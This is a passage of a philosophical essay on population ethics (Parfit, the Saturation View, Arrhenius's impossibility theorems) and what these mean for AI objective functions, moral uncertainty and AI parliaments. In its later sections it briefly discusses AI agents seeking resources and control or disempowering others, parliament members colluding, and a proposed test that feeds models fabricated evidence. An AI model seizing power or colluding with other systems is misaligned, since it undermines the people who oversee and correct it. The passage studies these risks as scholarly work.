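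According to the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle, when outcomes contain different numbers of people, an outcome is better in one way if it gives people a greater sum of benefits, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Parfit compares a million people at welfare level 1,000 with 100 billion people at level 1. The second population has 100 times the total welfare, but each person in the first has 1,000 times as much. He judged that the first population is better and that the principle does not imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

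Masny (2019), in *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle*, replies that we need only add more people. Ten trillion people at 1 have 10,000 times the sum of the first population, which is ten times as strong a consideration as the one on the other side. Parfit himself allowed that much greater benefits to all can outweigh slightly greater benefits to each. Masny considers three repairs:

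- The benefit to each could always come first. But then one person at 80 would be better than a million at 79.
- The benefit to each could have more weight. Z would then just need more people.
- A tenfold difference in welfare could be the most that numbers can make up for. But then a million people at 10 are better than a thousand at 100, and a billion at 1 are better than the million at 10, yet the billion at 1 are worse than the thousand at 100. This violates transitivity, which Parfit defended in the same article.

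In its simplest form, the principle ranks populations in which everyone has the same positive welfare by the number of people times the *square* of their welfare, whereas the total view doesn't square it. On both views, value grows without limit as people are added, so a large enough Z ranks higher. To outrank a million people at level 1,000, Z needs more than a trillion people at level 1, compared with more than a billion on the total view. Masny thinks the conclusion is somewhat easier to accept because Z must be larger and because the principle gives weight to how good each life is.

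Parfit had conceded that the dual principle might contribute to an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, but he expected his other beliefs to block that argument. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that his late ideas together make up a Theory X. The dual principle solves the non-identity problem. Parfit's Simple View, on which further good lives never lose value, removes the limit on value that led to the Absurd Conclusion. The imprecise lexical view deals with the Repugnant Conclusion and the Mere Addition Paradox.

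The combined theory meets the four requirements if we can accept its verdict on Raised A+ and B, but some of its other implications are surprising. In 1984 Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war. On the combined theory, which difference is greater depends on what the survivors can rebuild. If their descendants would have barely good lives for millions of years, the difference between peace and the first war is greater, because the first war destroys the best things.

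Suffering is also a problem for the theory. In an unpublished draft, Parfit suggested that if the ancient Greeks had abolished slavery and so lost most of their great achievements, history might have been only imprecisely as good as it was, even though they ought to have abolished it. Beard and Kaczmarek think the theory should include a special concern for suffering, but leave the details to later work.

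Imprecision also doesn't solve the problem Thornley raises about small risks. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that a good that is unlikely to exist becomes roughly comparable with lesser goods, so a series of acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. But on this view, there must be some step in the series where a vast gain doesn't make up for a minute increase in risk.

### The Saturation View

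Parfit's appeal to the best things in life brings in more than how well off people are. Another theory also does this, by giving weight to variety. William MacAskill developed it with Christian Tarsney and set it out in *The Saturation View*, a Forethought draft from April 2026.

MacAskill starts from a problem for almost every existing axiology. He compares a world with a vast number of very good and very different lives to one in which the same number of people all live exact copies of the best of those lives. The varied world seems better, but two common principles imply that it is worse. Under Pareto, a change is an improvement if it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Under Anonymity, two populations are equally good if they have the same number of people at each welfare level. If three different lives have welfare levels of 98, 99 and 100, then raising them all to 100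 is an improvement by Pareto. By Anonymity, the result is as good as three copies of the life at 100, so the three copies are better than the original three lives.

With limited resources, these principles favour making as many copies as possible of the life that yields the most welfare per unit of resources. MacAskill calls this the monoculture problem, and thinks it could become a practical one if people can create and copy digital minds. If you could live for an extraordinarily long time, you would probably not choose to repeat the best experience for ever, even if it were guaranteed never to bore you. This suggests that variety is valuable for reasons beyond helping us learn or our uncertainty about what is good.

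On the Saturation View, welfare levels alone do not determine the value of a population. The view arranges all possible kinds of experience in a space, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value at its own location and at those nearby, and the more good experiences of similar kinds there already are, the less another one adds.

MacAskill illustrates this with a grid of nine cells. The central cell is for near-neutral experiences, and the other eight are for different kinds of stronger experience. A stronger experience divides its welfare equally among its own cell and all adjacent cells, including diagonal ones, while a near-neutral experience affects only the central cell. If a cell receives a total of *x*, its brightness is φ(x) = x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Bad experiences produce a separate, negative brightness in the same way. The value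 of a world is its positive brightness minus its negative brightness, summed over all cells.

| Good experiences in the world | Value with 48 units of welfare | Upper limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| all of one kind, at the middle of a side | 5.3 | 6 |
| the eight stronger kinds, 6 units each | 7.4 | 9 |
| only barely good ones | 0.98 | 1 |

The same amount of welfare is worth more when it is spread over more kinds, and no number of barely good experiences can be worth as much as 1. If A contains vast numbers of every stronger kind, its value is close to 9. Adding barely good experiences to A raises its value slightly, so the first step of the paradox is an improvement. The argument fails at the next step, which would make everyone equally well off at a barely good level. Non-Anti-Egalitarianism still holds if every experience keeps its kind, but the stronger kinds do not exist at that level,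 so the step to Z destroys almost all the variety in A.

Unlike the variable-value views, this theory has a fairly good answer to the objection from Egyptology. If ancient Egyptian experiences were unlike those of future people, they belong to a different part of the range of possible experiences, so they make no difference to the value of new lives. If the past already contained trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society, it would not be strange to prefer creating something new.

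The drawback is that Pareto can fail when a gain in welfare comes with a loss of variety. A change that makes everyone slightly better off by giving them all the same experiences can make the world worse.

### Confinement, ceilings and cheap suffering

The escape from the paradox depends on an assumption MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement: barely good experiences, however many and varied, can never be worth as much as better ones can. One defence is that we should draw the landscape to fit our considered judgements, including the judgement that Z is worse than A. This is legitimate, but the theory then assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion is false instead of explaining why. The other defence is that barely good experiences really are less varied, because some kinds of experience, such as creative insight, can't be almost neutral in the way a bicycle ride can.

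This second defence does not work for whole lives, because a life of ecstasies and agonies that almost cancel out is barely worth living yet can contain every kind of experience. MacAskill prefers to count experiences. He accepts the Repugnant Conclusion for such "rollercoaster" lives and does not find it repugnant in their case. Counting whole lives instead would be a problem too, because the theory would favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

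MacAskill acknowledges that the view violates General Non-Extreme Priority, the condition in Arrhenius's theorem that lets enough large gains make up for one slight loss. Suppose the good experiences in the nine-cell world are already worth 8.999. If one person's suffering at a corner of the grid worsens from −4 to −4.1, the world loses about 0.025, but raising any number of other people to excellent lives can add at most 0.001. MacAskill replaces the condition with one that applies only where the landscape still has enough room for improvement. This restriction is reasonable if all that matters is filling the landscape, but less reasonable from the perspective of the people who would have had excellent lives.

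A similar calculation threatens Mere Addition. Take a world that is almost fully lit and contains no suffering, and add a person with 10 units of joy and 4 units of suffering at a corner of the grid. The joy adds almost nothing and the suffering subtracts 2, so adding a life well worth living makes the world worse. Beard and Kaczmarek's version of the Absurd Conclusion also returns. Imagine a group with enormous happiness of every kind and very little suffering of every kind. One such group is worth almost 9. As more identical groups are added, the extra happiness adds almost nothing but the suffering keeps accumulating, so the total value falls towards zero.

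Suffering eventually reaches its ceiling too, and MacAskill considers the resulting problem the strongest argument against the view. Suppose a world contains 4,000 units of one corner kind of suffering and nothing good. Doubling the suffering lowers the value by only about 0.002, while adding one barely good experience, at 0.005, raises it by about the same amount as that experience's value. The theory therefore counts the two changes together as an improvement. MacAskill calls this the "cheap suffering" problem, and it is close to what Arrhenius found in Sider's variant.

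The obvious repair is to let suffering add up without limit, but then enough barely negative lives would outweigh any amount of bliss. The view would also be fanatical about suffering. We should then accept certain, enormous suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger amount, even if the alternative was almost certain to be a utopia. MacAskill argues that we must choose between accepting fanaticism, letting additional suffering count for very little, and giving up the rule of maximising expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability.

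He would set the ceiling on the badness of suffering astronomically high, so that extra suffering would rarely count for little. Suffering would add up almost normally until there were vast numbers of near-copies. The theory could then imply, as Parfit believed, that Hell Two is far worse than Hell One. But Parfit objected to any such ceiling, however high.

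## What the theorems mean for the values given to an AI

Many AI systems maximise an objective function, which ranks the outcomes the system might bring about by giving each a score. If the outcomes differ in how many people live and how well, the function contains a population axiology, whether or not its designers intended one. Peter Eckersley (2018), then director of research at the Partnership on AI, drew a practical lesson from this in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, which he revised in 2019.

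Eckersley's argument starts from Arrhenius's 2000 proof that every complete ordering of populations violates at least one of six conditions, each backed by a strong moral intuition. An objective function gives a complete ordering, so a system that maximises one will act against a strong intuition in some possible case, and the function will not mark that case as doubtful. He concludes that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have objective functions in this strict sense.

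Eckersley's examples include autonomous weapons, software that assesses defendants' risk to society, and AI that takes important actions without its designers' input. Another is a system that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests, and so trades off patients' lifespans, quality of life and fertility. He sets aside self-driving cars that must choose whom to hit, a situation he considers very rare. The argument applies better to fertility treatment, which affects who will exist, than to bail decisions, which hardly do. No hospital will ever have to choose between populations like A and Z, but Eckersley replies that the same tensions are already present in small decisions.

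Eckersley also thinks it doesn't help to let the system learn its objective from people. If it learns a complete ordering, the theorems apply to that ordering too, and the supervisors' choices between pairs of outcomes will reflect the same conflict. Mixing several theories into one score brings back the problem in another form. For example, a weighting of total against average welfare that seems sensible for today's population could leave the average with almost no influence once technology allows a much larger population. Another option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as Huemer does, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build this into a system while people disagree so much about which one to accept.

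### From impossibility to uncertainty

Eckersley proposes replacing an objective function with either a partially ordered preference, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked, or a probability distribution over complete orderings. In the second case, the system might assign a 70% probability to one outcome being better than another.

Ng's three populations show how both work. A has a million people at welfare 100, A+ adds another 199 million people at 0.5, and Z has 200 million people at 1. Suppose we want A to be better than Z, Z to be better than A+, and A+ to be better than A. Three theories from earlier sections each violate a different one of these rankings.

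| Theory | Ranking, best first | Demand it violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average view | A, Z, A+ | A+ better than A |
| Total view | Z, A+, A | A better than Z |
| Sider's variant | A+, A, Z | Z better than A+ |

A partially ordered preference cannot resolve a circle of demands by leaving just one pair unranked, say A and Z. If Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A by transitivity, so the pair is ranked after all. The same reasoning works for a circle of any length. Eckersley infers that at least two of the demands must be left uncertain, and calls this an uncertainty theorem.

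His theorem for probability distributions implies that, with *n* demands, at least one has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being violated. This is because every complete ordering violates at least one demand in the circle, so the probabilities of violation must add up to at least 1. In the example the bound is 1/3, and a system that gives equal probability to the three theories meets it exactly, because each demand fails on one theory out of three.

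The longer the proof, the less doubt the bound requires about each step. If welfare is finitely fine-grained, every ranking violates at least one of the five conditions in Arrhenius's 2011 theorem, so at least one condition must have a probability of 1/5 or more of being false. But the proof uses some conditions repeatedly, and the earlier example took 98 rounds of Non-Elitism. If each round counts as a separate comparison, the circle has more than 100 steps, and a system could be 99% confident of every step. Such a system would satisfy Eckersley's theorem while showing almost no doubt about any choice it actually faced.

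### Unranked options and the need to act

Leaving pairs of populations unranked does not satisfy the conditions of Arrhenius's 2011 theorem, which he proved without assuming a complete ordering. Four of his five conditions require one population to be at least as good as another, and the fifth requires it to be better, so an unranked pair meets none of them. Thornley points out that his version for risky prospects does not assume completeness either, which matters because an AI system chooses between prospects.

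Eckersley grants that leaving a pair unranked fails a condition, "but only weakly". Declining to compare Z and A does differ from declaring Z better. But the substitute also leaves compelling conditions unsatisfied, so the theorems alone cannot show that it is preferable to an objective function. Eckersley also needs the claim that withholding a verdict is less bad than giving a wrong one, which is plausible when a system advises people who will decide for themselves, but less so when it has to act.

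He suggests that a system that must choose among unranked options could do nothing, ask a human, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, search for a clearly better one, or do research to break the tie. He admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing also affects who will live and how well.

Treating unranked options as equally acceptable can go wrong over several choices. Suppose a system planning a settlement can still revise its plan, and it ranks A above Z but leaves A+ unranked against both. It may switch from A to A+, since neither is worse, and then from A+ to Z for the same reason. It has then replaced A with a plan it ranks as worse. The system can avoid this by recording the plans it has given up and refusing any plan worse than one of them. But then whether it may switch from A+ to Z depends on whether it gave up A earlier, which has nothing to do with how good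 A+ and Z are.

Acting on probabilities can lead the system in a circle. In the example above, if it always switches to the plan that is more likely to be better, it will go from A to A+, from A+ to Z and from Z back to A, with two-thirds confidence each time. Eckersley suggests a more cautious rule, under which the system takes the action most likely to be best only if it beats the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. When all three plans are available, each has a one-third chance of being best, so the system would ask. That may be the right thing to do, but the supervisor will often have the same three conflicting intuitions.

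Eckersley also hopes that uncertainty would make powerful systems safer. He conjectures that agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. He reasons that those who are unsure what is right tend to tolerate other people's freedom to act. He has not proved either conjecture, and the second is doubtful. An agent unsure whether to follow the total view or the average view could use more resources and control to pursue either. It would need a reason to leave decisions to others, such as thinking that their judgement is better than its own or that their freedom matters in itself.

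### How far rival theories agree about policy

None of this would matter much if the theories recommended the same actions. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, Budolfson and Spears (2022) argue that they usually do. Their main example is climate change. They argue that the right climate policy depends little on whether a smaller population is better, because population size changes slowly. Today's girls will become mothers even if birth rates fall at once. On the projections they use, an instant worldwide move to replacement-level fertility and mortality would leave about 9 billion people in 2050 instead of 10 billion. Emissions would be only about 10% lower, when they should be approaching zero.

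The total view and the average view also both favour cutting emissions as fast as politics allows. On the average view, the most ambitious feasible policy is justified because climate damage lowers average welfare. A planner who switches to the total view has a further reason to choose the same policy. The two views may disagree about the details or about how bad a slower policy would be, but governments can rarely control policy that finely.

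Budolfson and Spears argue that the average view can favour a larger future population even if everyone in it is worse off than people in a smaller one would be. The average includes past people, who were on the whole worse off than future people are likely to be. Suppose 100 billion people have lived at an average welfare of 10. If 10 billion more live at 50, the average over all time is about 13.6. If 100 billion more live at 40 instead, the average is 25. The total also rises, from 1.5 trillion to 5 trillion, so the average and total views both favour the larger future. The argument depends on counting past lives, which Parfit criticised because it would make research in Egyptology relevant to whether we should have children.

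The agreement does not extend to choices about very large future populations. An AI might have to choose between a quadrillion future people at welfare level 100 and a quintillion at level 1. Past people would make almost no difference to the average, which would be close to 100 with the smaller population and close to 1 with the larger. The average view therefore ranks the smaller population far higher, while the total view ranks the larger one higher because it has ten times the total welfare. Budolfson and Spears rely on limits to what governments can do within decades, and they allow that theories which rank some larger population above business as usual may disagree about which future is best. An AI that decided how to settle other planets, or which digital minds to copy (where MacAskill's monoculture problem arises), would have far fewer such limits.

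They have another reply that does not depend on feasibility. When we add people to an existing population, the average view and the variable-value views also imply versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose 10 billion people already exist with a welfare level of −100. Adding 10 million excellent lives at 100 raises the average only to about −99.8, whereas adding a trillion lives at 1 raises it to 0. The average view therefore favours adding the barely good lives. Budolfson and Spears prove similar results for a wide range of theories and conclude that we should stop requiring a theory to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

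If they are right, a designer could adopt the total view without ignoring a genuine constraint, and Eckersley's argument would be much weaker. But one can accept their proof and still insist that A is better than Z when nobody else exists. In their example, the option with the barely good lives ranks higher because those lives dilute the misery in the average. This is a familiar fault of the average view and gives little reason to prefer Z to A.

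### A parliament of AIs

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, approach moral uncertainty by dividing power among several systems. They address a different threat: arguments that our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without tracking moral truth. An AI that found such an argument convincing might change its values drastically. Huemer's case against our intuitive rejection of Z is similar, since it also explains an intuition in order to discredit it.

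Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which designers could produce by varying the architecture, training data or prompts. The members can affect the world only by voting, and the parliament acts only when agreement is high. They hope that different arguments will mislead different members, so that a bad argument leads to inaction, which people can later correct by updating the members. As a test, they suggest giving three copies of a language model the outlooks of a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The experimenters would show the copies fabricated evidence that the belief that premature death is bad evolved for reasons unrelated to moral facts. The copies, not knowing that the person is hypothetical, would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget. The design passes if at least one copy votes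 no.

Dale and Saad do not need a complete ordering, so this avoids one of Eckersley's objections to parliaments, that combining theories into a complete ordering makes the theorems apply again. But if the members are the three theories in the table above, a parliament that decides by majority would cycle from A to A+ to Z and back to A. One that needs consensus would never switch, because every possible switch has at least one member against it. It would keep whichever population it started with, whether A or Z.

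A bias towards the status quo is reasonable when deciding whether to kill someone, because waiting does little harm and a mistake is permanent. Dale and Saad acknowledge that the approach loses much of its appeal when inaction is dangerous, as in combat or highway driving, and that a large parliament that required consensus might almost never act. They also worry that members who debate with one another could collude. They think it is largely a question for experiments whether the approach works beyond debunking arguments.

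### Disagreement between people

Much work on AI values addresses a different problem, which is that people disagree with one another. *Mission Impossible: Universal Moral Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, considers a single language model that serves groups with conflicting moral judgements about the same actions. It proves that no single policy, apart from degenerate ones, can satisfy all the groups, and that under stronger disagreement a compromise can be misaligned with every one of them. Each group's judgements are coherent on their own. Arrhenius's theorems, by contrast, concern principles that one person may hold together, so they would still apply if everyone agreed.

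Giving each group its own model could help when the groups disagree about, say, what counts as offensive, but it doesn't help when a single user believes that A is better than Z, Z better than A+, and A+ better than A. It also helps little with choices about future populations, because the groups have to share one future.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, draw a similar distinction between moral aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a choice, and social aggregation, which combines different people's views. They argue that developers cannot avoid moral aggregation by relying on social aggregation, because someone still has to make moral decisions about whose views count, how to measure them and which voting rule to use.

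Baum and Slavkovik's own account of moral aggregation shows how easily one can assume a disputed axiology without noticing. Their "minimal and widely accepted" constraints on combining values include the rule that adding a positive value must raise the overall score. The rule seems harmless when the values are different merits of one action, but they intend their framework to cover the welfare of different people as well. There, the rule implies that adding anyone with positive welfare makes a population better, which is a stronger claim than the Mere Addition Principle. Together with Non-Anti-Egalitarianism, it implies that A+ is better than A and that Z is better than A+.

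### What AI companies have published

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published documents about how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training, though some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. The constitution encourages Claude to treat ethics as an open field of inquiry and to try to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions", and it does not prescribe a fixed ethical framework. The blogger rickmossart, in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, wanted firmer guidance. In its summary, Anthropic says that it wants Claude to show good judgement in practical decisions despite moral uncertainty and disagreement.

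This is closer to Eckersley's probability distributions than to an objective function, and his bound applies. A model with coherent probabilities must give at least one of the three demands about A, A+ and Z a probability of two-thirds or less, however good its judgement is. Calibration would also not determine which plan it should choose.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Rules for behaviour need not rank populations, and a model that answers questions or writes code usually doesn't need to either. But a model that plans a settlement for a trillion people has to rank them, because choosing one plan over another favours one possible population over another, even if the model never states a reason.
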